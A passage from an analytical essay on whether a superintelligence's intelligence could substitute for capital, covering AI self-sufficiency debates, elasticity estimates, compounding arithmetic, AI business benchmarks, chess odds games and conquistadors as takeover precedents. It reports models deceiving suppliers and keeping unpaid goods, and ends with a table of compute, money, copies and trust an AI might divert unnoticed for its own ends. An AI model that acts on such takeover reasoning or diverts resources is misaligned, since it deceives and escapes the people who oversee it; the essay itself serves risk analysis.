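Amodei's main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise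 that it could edit genes. Successful projects also often had little money.

If funding were the scarce input, we would expect the best-funded projects to make most of these discoveries. Amodei's examples suggest otherwise, but he chose them himself, and even a poorly funded biologist uses a laboratory, equipment and published results that other people paid for. A superintelligence with no access to a laboratory would be much worse off than a scientist with a small grant.

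Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from data that people already have. It couldn't deduce how a liver works from the laws of physics alone, because livers could have evolved differently. It would therefore need some observations, though it might need far fewer than human scientists do.

### An AI economy without human labour

An AI system would depend least on other people's capital if it had its own economy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discusses what that would take with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep increasing its population after every human had died. Such an AI would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips from the silicon, run power stations, and build and repair the robots that did all this work.

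Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't useful yet. Cotra suspects that the robots mostly lack good enough brains. If so, more intelligence would make existing machines more valuable, just as a good driver makes a car more valuable. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can heal, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. He mentions a company whose delivery robots already seemed to work well when he saw them on a university campus. Six years later the company was much larger, but the robots still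 weren't everywhere.

Cotra and Lee disagree about the number of robots less than you might expect. Cotra assumes that factories make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, they would have made 100 million within 14 years and a billion within 17. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to reach numbers like these once someone has a good enough prototype, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

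A superintelligence might also lack the knowledge to run all this equipment. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable. AI systems may also become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's example counts as much against the claim that capital matters more than intelligence as for it, because it also shows that owning a chip factory is worth little without the intelligence to run it.

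Cotra and Lee both think AI could get by with unskilled human help well before it could manage with none. People wearing cameras and earpieces could follow a system's instructions, so they wouldn't need expertise of their own. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she thinks this could fall to thousands if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more than thousands, because people have to be on site when a machine can't finish a job, such as at a particular mine in Chile. The number matters because, as Cotra points out, a system that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them or find willing helpers.

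Cotra also describes a way to skip most of the robots. A superintelligence in a data centre could direct laboratory research until it had small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Intelligence would replace the most capital in this scenario, which resembles Yudkowsky's protein scenario. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something, but he thinks it could take decades.

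### Which values of σ each position needs

Only the first two values in this table come from data on the inputs in question.

| Setting | Inputs | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Computing power and researchers | 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, baseline estimate |
| AI research | Frontier experiments and researchers | About 0 | Whitfill and Wu, alternative estimate |
| AI research | Different research tasks | 0.61 | Tadepalli, value from an economic model of AI automation |
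| Whole economy | Physical production and intelligence | 0.6 | Kording and Marinescu, value from American manufacturing |
| Example economy | Physical and cognitive tasks | 1 | Bara, assumption |

On the marginal reading, impact depends more on capital only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and capital, is well below 1 in whatever the system is trying to do. A value of 0.6 would be low enough in physical production, while 0.9 would leave room for very large gains from intelligence alone. σ also has to stay low, and better simulations or machines that don't need scarce parts could raise it.

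People who think intelligence can replace capital outright need σ to be above 1. In AI research, they can cite Whitfill and Wu's baseline, as long as frontier experiments aren't the real constraint. They could also accept Tadepalli's lower value if efficiency keeps improving fast enough. In physical production, they have no estimate above 1 to cite, so their case depends on σ rising over time.

σ could easily be high in AI research and low in physical production. A system might then become far more intelligent on the computers it already had, only to find that its few machines limited what it could make. As in the earlier worked example, the marginal reading would become more true of such a system as it improved itself. It would also have a strong reason to use its intelligence to acquire machines, and σ says nothing about how quickly it could do that.

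## How fast can an AI system grow a small stake?

A system that had to pay for its machines would first have to make its money grow. If it reinvests everything it earns and grows at a steady rate, its capital K after t years follows

ln K(t) = ln K₀ + g·t.

K₀ is the initial endowment and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate g is the logarithm of the factor by which the capital multiplies each year, so at 10 per cent a year it is ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The formula gives a straight line on a graph of ln K against time. The endowment determines the line's starting height, and skill affects its slope, g.

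Suppose a system starts with $1 million and wants $1 trillion.

| Growth each year | g | Time from $1 million to $1 trillion | Time saved by starting with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.095 | 145 years | 24 years |
| Doubling | 0.69 | 20 years | 3.3 years |
| Fourteenfold | 2.64 | 5 years | 0.9 years |

A larger endowment saves less time for a better investor. Starting with $10 million instead of $1 million always cuts the time by a sixth, because it removes one of the six tenfold increases the system needs. That saves 24 years for a system that would need 145, but less than one year for a system that would need five.

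Elasticities lead to the same conclusion. The elasticity of later capital to the endowment is always 1, since 1 per cent more at the start means 1 per cent more at the end. The elasticity to the growth rate is g·t, which keeps rising. It passes 1 once the stake has grown about 2.7-fold, which takes ten and a half years at 10 per cent a year but only four or five months at fourteenfold growth. After that, a slightly better growth rate is worth more than a slightly larger stake. (A 1 per cent rise in g is not a 1 per cent rise in intelligence, so the problem of units remains.)

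In the formula, g stays the same however large K becomes. If larger stakes grew faster, leads would widen, as in Davidson's argument about countries. If larger stakes grew more slowly, a small investor's early growth would be a poor guide to its later growth.

### Tests in simulated businesses

The fourteenfold rate in the table comes from a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers gave the model a simulated business and a fixed sum of money, then measured how much it had at the end of the year. Tests like this go back to *Vending-Bench*, which Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed partly to measure whether models could acquire capital, since many scenarios of dangerous AI require that ability. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

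Newer tests cover several kinds of business:

- In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a single vending machine for a simulated year.
- Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *E-Commerce Bench*, let it run up to four online shops for a year. About a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent.
- Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Business Arena*, have it trade across borders, with tariffs, permits and competing sellers.
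- He, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *YC-Bench*, put it in charge of a start-up that takes on contracts for clients.
- Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, give it a subscription-software company to run for 500 days.

| Test | Researchers | Starting stake | Best model's final funds | Multiple of stake | Best reference strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Andon Labs | $500 | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | 31 | $63,000 |
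| E-Commerce Bench | Fan and colleagues | ¥100,000 | ¥1,431,425 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 14 | – |
| Business Arena | Pan and colleagues | $80,000 | $188,488 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2.4 | $436,195 |
| YC-Bench | He and colleagues | $200,000 | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6) | 6.4 | – |
| CEO-Bench | Chen and colleagues | $1 million | $12.63 million (Claude Fable 5) | 12.6 | $15.76 million |

The CEO-Bench figure for Fable 5 is the best of three runs, while the other models' figures are averages over three to ten runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the $63,000 as Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn.

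Within each test, every model starts with the same stake, so the very large differences in results come from the models and from luck. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with more than 1,200 times as much money on average as Qwen3.5-Plus, the weakest of the 18 models. Each newer Qwen release did better than the last, with averages of about ¥1,100, ¥47,000, ¥165,000 and ¥416,000. However, Alibaba's Qwen team made these models and also led the design of the test. In Business Arena, the 15 models' averages ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51 per cent of all runs lost money.

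If each model multiplied its money by the same factor at any scale, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which roughly quadrupled its money, would need to start with about ¥344,000 to finish level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that lost money would lose more with a larger stake.

But a model's growth rate seems to depend on how well its habits suit the business, as well as on how well it reasons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in Business Arena but 14th of 18 in E-Commerce Bench, where it went bankrupt in two of its five runs. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 earned less than half as much at its maximum reasoning setting as at the setting below. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

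Much simpler programs also did better than the best models. Chen and colleagues wrote a set of fixed rules that runs without a language model. It keeps prices constant, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. It made $15.76 million, more than any of the 16 models. But they picked the best version after trying many settings, whereas a model had to learn about the market while its money was at stake. The best strategy in Business Arena earned more than twice the top model's average using only information that was also available to the models, although the same people designed the market and the strategy.

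### Where more capital would have helped

Business Arena gives some evidence of whether the models needed more money. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22 per cent of its starting capital, so doubling its stake would probably have left even more money idle. MiniMax M3 invested 61 per cent but got stuck with stock that sold slowly. MiniMax M2.5 traded without the required permits and paid fines averaging $51,750, on a stake of $80,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro invested 199 per cent of its starting capital over the run because it kept spending its sales revenue on new stock.

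Pan and colleagues also measured the value of particular skills by changing one part of a fixed strategy at a time. Choosing products based on evidence of demand added $63,600 compared with the better of two careless methods, and setting prices that covered all costs added $50,300. Each gain was more than half of the starting stake.

The weaker models, then, were limited mainly by skill, while some of the stronger ones ran short of cash. In E-Commerce Bench, a shop pays for its goods weeks before it receives the money from selling them, and no run received any before day 15. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before receiving any revenue, and might have survived with a larger stake.

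Yet some of the shortages were avoidable. Across all 90 runs, Fan and colleagues counted 177 mornings on which a model's bank account was overdrawn. On 66 of them, the model had enough money in its account with the sales platform to cover the shortfall but hadn't transferred it.

Keeping more cash in reserve made bankruptcy less likely but slowed growth. The two highest earners had the smallest average reserves among the 14 models that never went bankrupt. This trade-off would matter less to a richer owner, who could keep the same reserve and still invest more.

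The company in YC-Bench can't hire more workers, so extra capital would mostly have postponed bankruptcy. The best models grew their companies by working repeatedly for one or two clients, whose trust could cut the work needed on later contracts by up to half. This fits the argument that trust is a separate input. It also suggests that good judgement can build trust within a year, at least when the clients are simulated.

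### Bankruptcy and compounding

An average multiple can be misleading when the investor plans to reinvest everything. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in its best CEO-Bench run and went bankrupt in the other two, around day 190. If the bankruptcies count as zero, it nearly quadrupled its money on average. But a system that repeatedly staked everything on a business with a two-in-three chance of failure would have nothing left to reinvest after its first failure, and its chance of surviving five rounds would be only 0.4 per cent.

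Three runs are far too few to estimate the true risk, but a larger endowment could still matter even to a very good investor, because it allows diversification. With $10 million, a system could set up ten such companies at once, each with $1 million. If their failures were independent, the chance of losing everything would fall from 67 per cent to about 2 per cent.

A system with a small stake could instead choose safer businesses, but it would then grow more slowly, and a larger initial stake would again save it more time. In CEO-Bench, Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 avoided bankruptcy in all their runs, but none finished with even half of the original $1 million.

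### An experiment with both money and models

All of these tests hold the starting stake constant and vary the model. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) comes closest to varying both. It placed 100 AI agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and held money, and some owned businesses.

In one experiment, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. Nearly two simulated weeks later, a comparison with agents who had received nothing showed that the recipients still had 96.7 per cent of the money. They had spent an estimated 3 to 4 per cent, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

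The agents hadn't made their money grow, either. When the growth rate g is close to zero, the compounding formula makes the starting endowment decisive, and in this town it nearly was. An agent's initial wealth rank correlated at 0.96 with its rank two weeks later. In longer runs, the correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though only one run lasted 26 weeks.

In a separate experiment, Regmi and colleagues switched the model behind all the agents from Qwen3.8-27B to gpt-oss-20b. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and agents moved between wealth groups much more often. Each measured outcome changed in the same direction in all nine matched comparisons.

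The grant of about a fifth of median wealth went to only some agents, while the new model ran all of them, so comparing the grant with the 23 per cent doesn't show that money and models mattered about equally. The change of model also didn't isolate the effect of intelligence, because gpt-oss-20b failed more than twice as often when it used the town's economic tools. Regmi and colleagues list no obvious way for agents to invest savings in a new business, so the money had little chance to grow.

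Regmi and colleagues made the grant only in runs with the Qwen model, so we can't tell whether a better model would have done more with it. None of the business tests tries different amounts of starting capital with models of different capability either.

Such an experiment could be fairly simple, because Fan and colleagues have published their code. Someone could give several models stakes of ¥100,000 and ¥1 million in the same simulated year. If GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied the larger stake by fourteen too, it would finish with about ¥14 million, which would mean that the effects of capital and skill multiply. If it made only the same profit as before, it would finish with ¥2.3 million, which would mean that the shops had no profitable use for the extra money.

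### Trials with real money

AI systems have had more trouble running real businesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first, it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Futurism reports that in a similar trial at a newspaper, an AI system with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

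Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents often prioritized pleasing customers over making money. One offered customers credit towards its happy-hour prices, in effect borrowing from them on terrible terms.

The models in those early trials are now old, and newer ones do much better in simulation. So the losses are weak evidence of what a current model could earn, and even weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could. They do illustrate that real customers enjoy finding ways to exploit a machine, a difficulty that simulations can miss.

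In a later, larger experiment, Andon Labs gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, and asked it to manage a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The rent is $7,500 a month. If it came out of the $100,000, rent alone would use up the money in a little over 13 months. With $1,000, Luna couldn't have rented the shop. Small stakes may therefore grow slowly in businesses with high fixed costs, however able the manager. Andon Labs opened the shop mainly to find out what the system can't yet do, so the shop's profits won't cleanly measure how fast such a system could grow a stake.

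### Market capacity

A large stake is limited by market capacity, the amount of money a strategy can absorb before its own size lowers its returns. An investor who buys $10,000 of a company's shares hardly affects the price, but one who buys $1 billion pushes the price up while buying and down while selling, and so loses part of the expected gain.

The best-known example is the Medallion fund, run by the American investment firm Renaissance Technologies. The fund was extremely profitable, and outsiders would have invested more in it. Renaissance closed it to them because adding much more money to its strategy would have lowered the return on every dollar. If skill had been the only limit, the firm could have accepted the money and earned the same return on all of it.

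To see how much this matters, suppose a strategy returns 50 per cent a year on small sums, and that the return falls by 5 percentage points for every $1 billion invested. With K in billions of dollars, the yearly profit is

0.5K − 0.05K².

The fund earns the most, $1.25 billion a year, when it holds $5 billion. At $10 billion, its trades move prices so much that no profit is left.

An investor who started with $1 million would reach $5 billion in about 22 years. Because the strategy has limited capacity, the investor should then keep $5 billion in it and take out the profit each year. If those profits earned 10 per cent a year elsewhere, reaching $1 trillion would take another 46 years, or 68 in total. It would have taken 34 years if the strategy's return had stayed at 50 per cent.

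Limited capacity also makes a large starting stake more valuable. A second investor with the same skill but $100 billion to start with could reach $1 trillion in about 6 years if capacity were unlimited, about 28 years sooner than the first investor. With limited capacity, it would take 23 or 24 years but get there about 45 years sooner. The lead is longer because the first investor would spend most of its time growing at the ordinary rate of 10 per cent, and a larger stake saves more time when growth is slow.

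A superintelligence could run hundreds of trading strategies at once, or start companies that sell things people want. Profits from trading depend largely on other investors' mistakes, which are limited in number. Building companies offers more room for growth, but the system might have to wait for factories and customers. How quickly its growth rate g would fall depends on how many good opportunities it could find, and nobody has measured this for an AI system.

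### Why the simulated multiples don't carry over

Extrapolating the fourteenfold growth from E-Commerce Bench gives absurd results. A system that started with $1 million would have more than $400 trillion after seven and a half years, about as much as Davidson's figure for all the physical capital in the rest of the world.

The simulated businesses have limited capacity too. A vending machine that earns $63,000 a year returns 126 times a stake of $500, but only about 6 per cent of a stake of $1 million. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that the best possible result in CEO-Bench is $2.2 billion, assuming sales to every group of customers at the highest price they would accept. That is 2,200 times the actual stake, but for a company that started with $10 billion, the same profit would be a gain of 22 per cent over 500 days.

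Competition lowers profits even at a small scale. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when it ran its vending machine alone, but $10,530 when Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran machines at the same location. In CEO-Bench, removing the simulated competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A system that grew rich in real markets would probably face more competition over time, as other firms copied its methods.

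The simulated markets may also be unusually easy to understand. In Business Arena, an agent can use public information about demand to rank opportunities, and that ranking can have a correlation of 0.97 with the hidden one. If such good information were public in a real market, competitors would use it until little profit remained. The main comparisons also use one simulated world per test, so a strategy that suits that world may fail in another.

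Some of the growth comes from behaviour that would be risky outside a simulation. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Real suppliers could sue or stop delivering. (Money that a system takes instead of earning raises separate questions about what it would start with.)

The models also don't have to pay their own usage fees. Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run cost $265 in these fees, which is trivial for a company with $1 million but more than half of a $500 stake. A small business might therefore be unable to afford the model that would make it grow, and slightly more starting capital could make a big difference at that stage.

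Human performance in these tests doesn't set an upper limit on a superintelligence. Current models still make mistakes that a competent shopkeeper would avoid, and a much better system might find opportunities that the tests' designers never thought of. How much market capacity would limit it depends on what it needs to buy. It could earn a few million dollars for laboratory work while its stake was still too small to move prices, but to own a large share of the world's factories, it would have to keep growing long after it could no longer profitably put more money into its best early strategies.

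## How much skill offsets a material disadvantage?

An AI system may come into conflict with much richer opponents while its own holdings are still small. Board games give the cleanest measurements of how much more skill it would need to offset this disadvantage, because a stronger player can give up a known amount of material before the first move. In chess, this is called playing at odds.

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. A player with a rating D points above an opponent's should score, on average,

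1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points implies a score of 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 implies 91 per cent. International masters usually have ratings of about 2400, and grandmasters have to reach 2500.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), the blogger titotal, with an estimated rating of 1100, played Stockfish 14, a program rated about 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it lost one game in about fifty, and without a knight, it won every game.

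titotal's method was to trade pieces. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, a full set is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the totals are 27 and 18, so a 30 per cent advantage has become 50 per cent. An extra rook helps less at first because it starts in a corner behind its own pawns, and Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference before the rook could do anything.

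titotal concludes that some resource advantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome. That must be right for some advantages, but the experiment makes them look much smaller than they are. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it is a queen down it has little reason to set traps that only a weak player would fall into. Its developers didn't train it to start without a queen, either.

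### Programs trained to play at odds

Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman and another developer describe the method in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025). A Leela network plays hundreds of thousands of games against networks that imitate human players, starting each one without a piece, and learns which mistakes people tend to make. When it searches for a move, it also assumes its opponent will keep playing like a human, however deep the search goes.

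These programs do far better than Stockfish did. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which Leela started without a queen. In blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, he lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Leela also won three of four blitz games without a queen against Jaan Ehlvest, a grandmaster once ranked fifth in the world, according to Kaufman's account quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025).

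Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to win a 30-game blitz match in which Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Strong players, mostly international masters and grandmasters, played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20 to 14.

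Blitz favours a program because people make more mistakes when they have to hurry. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz results prove nothing and asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman replies that Leela's results would be several hundred rating points lower in games that long, but that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes.

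Only one sizeable test has used long games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela played without a rook and the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, the result expected of a player rated 2321 with a full set of pieces. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Every human who won scored at least 97 per cent on a measure of how closely their moves matched a strong program's choices.

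### How much material a rating gap is worth

The table shows roughly which pairs of players would score evenly at each handicap. The first four rows are Kaufman's estimates, quoted by titotal, for games between people. The other rows come from Leela Chess Zero's results and estimates.

| Stronger side gives up | Weaker player's rating | Stronger player's rating | Gap that makes the game even |
|---|---|---|---|
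| Knight | 900 | 1100 | 200 |
| Knight | 1100 | 1400 | 300 |
| Knight | 1400 | 1800 | 400 |
| Knight | 1800 | 2400 | 600 |
| Knight, slow game | 2600 | about 3550 | 950 |
| Rook, slow game | 2400 | about 3550 | 1,150 |
| Two knights, slow game | 2000 | about 3550 | 1,550 |
| Rook, blitz | 2909 | about 3550 | 640 |
| Queen for a knight, blitz | 2582 | about 3550 | 970 |
| Queen, blitz | about 2400 | about 3550 | 1,150 |

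The 3550 figure is Stockfish's rating, used as a stand-in for Leela's. Programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so the gaps in the last six rows could easily be wrong by a few hundred points. Some estimates are also based on very few games. The one for a knight in slow games is based on a single win against an international master, and the one for two knights is Kaufman's guess after five games, three of them against children who were probably better than their ratings.

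Even so, the table shows that a knight is worth more rating points to better players. Kaufman thinks it is worth only about 50 points to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident anyway. Material and skill are complements in this sense, because a player needs skill to benefit from extra material. People opposing a superintelligence would have far more resources at first, but the benefit would depend on how well they used them.

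Time matters about as much as material. The chess engine Leela, playing without a rook, performs about 600 rating points better in blitz than in slow games. That gap is larger than the one between giving up a knight and giving up a rook. A system that thinks much faster than its opponents could overcome a larger disadvantage if it could force them to decide quickly. But it would lose much of this benefit if people could stop the contest for a week to think.

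The rating advantage needed to offset a point of material in chess varies. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts one point of material at about 70 rating points. But in slow games, the estimates for a missing knight and a missing rook differ by 200 rating points, even though Kaufman thinks a rook is worth only about one point more than a knight at the start of a game.

According to the forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds*, chess players rated below 1500 may need Leela to give up its queen and both rooks, almost half the value of its pieces and pawns, depending on the speed of the game. Stockfish, which isn't trained to exploit human mistakes, was about even with titotal when it gave up two bishops, so this training makes a very large difference to the material disadvantage a program can overcome.

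Results from casual games may exaggerate how much skill offsets a material disadvantage. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they start winning regularly, and that they play worse than usual because they copy Leela's fast pace.

### Go, and whether the advantage levels off

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. In January 2018, the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top player, and won. Informal estimates of the handicap the best professionals would need for an even game against today's programs range from two stones to about four.

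A two-stone handicap in Go is substantial. White usually gets about 7 points for moving second, which implies that a free move is worth about 14 points. By that measure, two stones are worth about 21 points and three about 35, while a few points can decide a professional game.

Go professionals used to guess that they would need a handicap of three or four stones against a perfect player. If they were right, the best programs are already close to the limit, and even a vastly more intelligent one could give them perhaps one more stone. But nobody knows how a perfect player would do against people, especially if it also knew their weaknesses.

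Tests between programs can't settle how much skill offsets a material disadvantage. In 2017, DeepMind reported that its newest version of AlphaGo could give a three-stone handicap to the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. DeepMind cautioned that the newer version would not necessarily be three stones better against people, because it had learned to exploit the older version's weaknesses.

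In chess, there must be a limit to the material disadvantage that skill can overcome, since no program could beat a human who had an extra queen and never made a serious mistake. Programs have approached that limit faster than experts expected. Kaufman recalled in 2025 that ten years earlier, the best program could barely compete without a knight against players rated 2100 in slow games. He now estimates that rating at about 2600. By the end of 2025, the network that Leela uses when playing without a rook hadn't improved for a year, but better ways of searching for moves were still making Leela stronger.

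Much of this progress came from learning how people play. Top programs mostly draw against each other with equal pieces, which suggests that more skill would add little in ordinary chess. But they still had a lot to gain from modeling weaker opponents better. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* guesses that Leela could improve moderately but not hugely, for example by studying its opponent's past games.

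### What games leave out

Games probably understate how much intelligence could help a side that starts with less. A chess player who is short of a rook can't buy or borrow one, or invent a new piece, and the rules forbid Bostrom's routes to resources, such as hacking and social manipulation. A game with few possible moves also leaves little room for skill. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can draw against any opponent. The real world offers far more options than chess does, so it probably leaves more room for skill.

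In other ways, games probably overstate the value of intelligence. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a player finds out quickly whether a move worked. Leela could lose hundreds of thousands of practice games without consequences. A system that planned to take over a company or a country could practise only in simulations, and might get only one real attempt.

Material advantages outside games can also be much larger than any in chess. Leela without its queen still has 77 per cent of its opponent's material. titotal points out that an AI system discovered early might face all the world's armies while depending on people for its electricity. A chess player who is ahead must still give the opponent a turn, but people who control a data centre could simply switch it off.

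### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three historical cases in which the weaker side could recruit, steal and negotiate. He argues that small groups have sometimes conquered large regions quickly even though they had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and often fought among themselves. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but in his view not enormously better. He concludes that a takeover by an AI system with few resources is less implausible than people often think.

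| Commander | Own force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 soldiers in 1519 | Aztec Empire, several million people | Captured the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 men in 1532 | Inca Empire, perhaps 10 million people | Captured the emperor, Atahualpa, in one afternoon |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | About 500 men at Hormuz in 1507 and 1,200 at Malacca in 1511 | Rich trading ports around the Indian Ocean | Took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, but failed at Aden |

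The numbers in the second column are misleading, because the conquerors rarely fought alone. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories largely to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother.

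Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. After readers objected that disease helped explain the Spanish conquest, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. But disease can't explain Albuquerque's victories, since people around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for centuries.

Albuquerque had ships with heavy guns, and Portugal sent him more. He also conquered much less than the other two. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese in Asia held ports and sea routes but depended on the tolerance of far stronger land empires. Albuquerque is therefore a better example of how a small force can profit than of how one can overthrow a large power.

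Kokotajlo's cases are also all famous successes. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four of the expedition's members eventually reached Mexico. He had much the same weapons and background as Cortés. If many such expeditions failed, the successes show that a small force can win, but not how likely it is to win.

Most of the Spanish conquerors' advantages over the Aztecs and Incas weren't intelligence. Their horses, swords and ships were capital that they started with. Their resistance to smallpox was neither capital nor intelligence, and their support from home came from an organisation that the commanders hadn't built. The native allies are harder to classify. Cortés needed skill to negotiate with the Tlaxcalans, but they supplied the warriors and were also using him against their own enemies. We have no reason to think the Spaniards reasoned better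 than the Aztecs or the Incas. They did have useful experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean, but that is closer to knowledge than to intelligence.

Cortés's earlier encounter with Narváez is better evidence that intelligence can offset a material disadvantage. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent Narváez to Mexico with a larger force than Cortés had, to arrest him. Cortés bribed some of Narváez's men, attacked at night and captured him. Most of the soldiers then joined Cortés, more than doubling his army. Both sides had Spanish weapons, so Cortés won mainly through planning and persuasion.

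The conquests therefore count against the growth reading of the claim about capital, since people with very little capital ended up controlling enormous amounts of it. They fit the marginal reading better, because without steel and horses, 168 men would probably have had little chance against Atahualpa's army, however clever their plan. An AI system would know far more about its opponents than Pizarro did about his, but it would start out in a society with the same technology and would have to invent and build any weapon its opponents lacked.

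## What a superintelligence would start with

A superintelligence would start inside a company that had already spent billions of dollars on computers for it, because training a very capable system takes enormous computing power. Its developer will want to sell its work, so on its first day it would probably have many copies, customers and connections to other software. The earlier examples of compounding gave an AI system $1 million and nothing else to keep the arithmetic simple, but a superintelligence is unlikely to start that way.

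Most of the resources a superintelligence runs on or manages would not be at its disposal. A bank clerk works in the bank's building and moves millions of dollars of customers' money, but can spend only a salary. We can divide an AI system's resources in the same way, into what it runs on, what it may direct for other people, and what it could use for its own ends. Only the last is an endowment in the full sense. It includes anything the system could divert without being stopped, even if someone else legally owns it.

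| Resource | What the system runs on | What it may direct for others | What it could use for its own ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips its developer owns or rents | Servers it manages for experiments | Computing time it could divert unnoticed |
| Copies | Copies that the developer and customers start | Agents it supervises on a project | Copies that would help it against instructions |
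| Tools and network access | Software the developer connects to it | Customers' code, files and accounts | Systems it could reach without permission |
| Users | Fees that pay for its chips | Work that users hand over | People who would do what it asked |
| Developer's money | Payments for chips and electricity | Budgets it has authority to spend | Money it could move without approval |
| Goodwill | Customers' trust in the developer | Decisions that people leave to it | Trust it could exploit without losing it |

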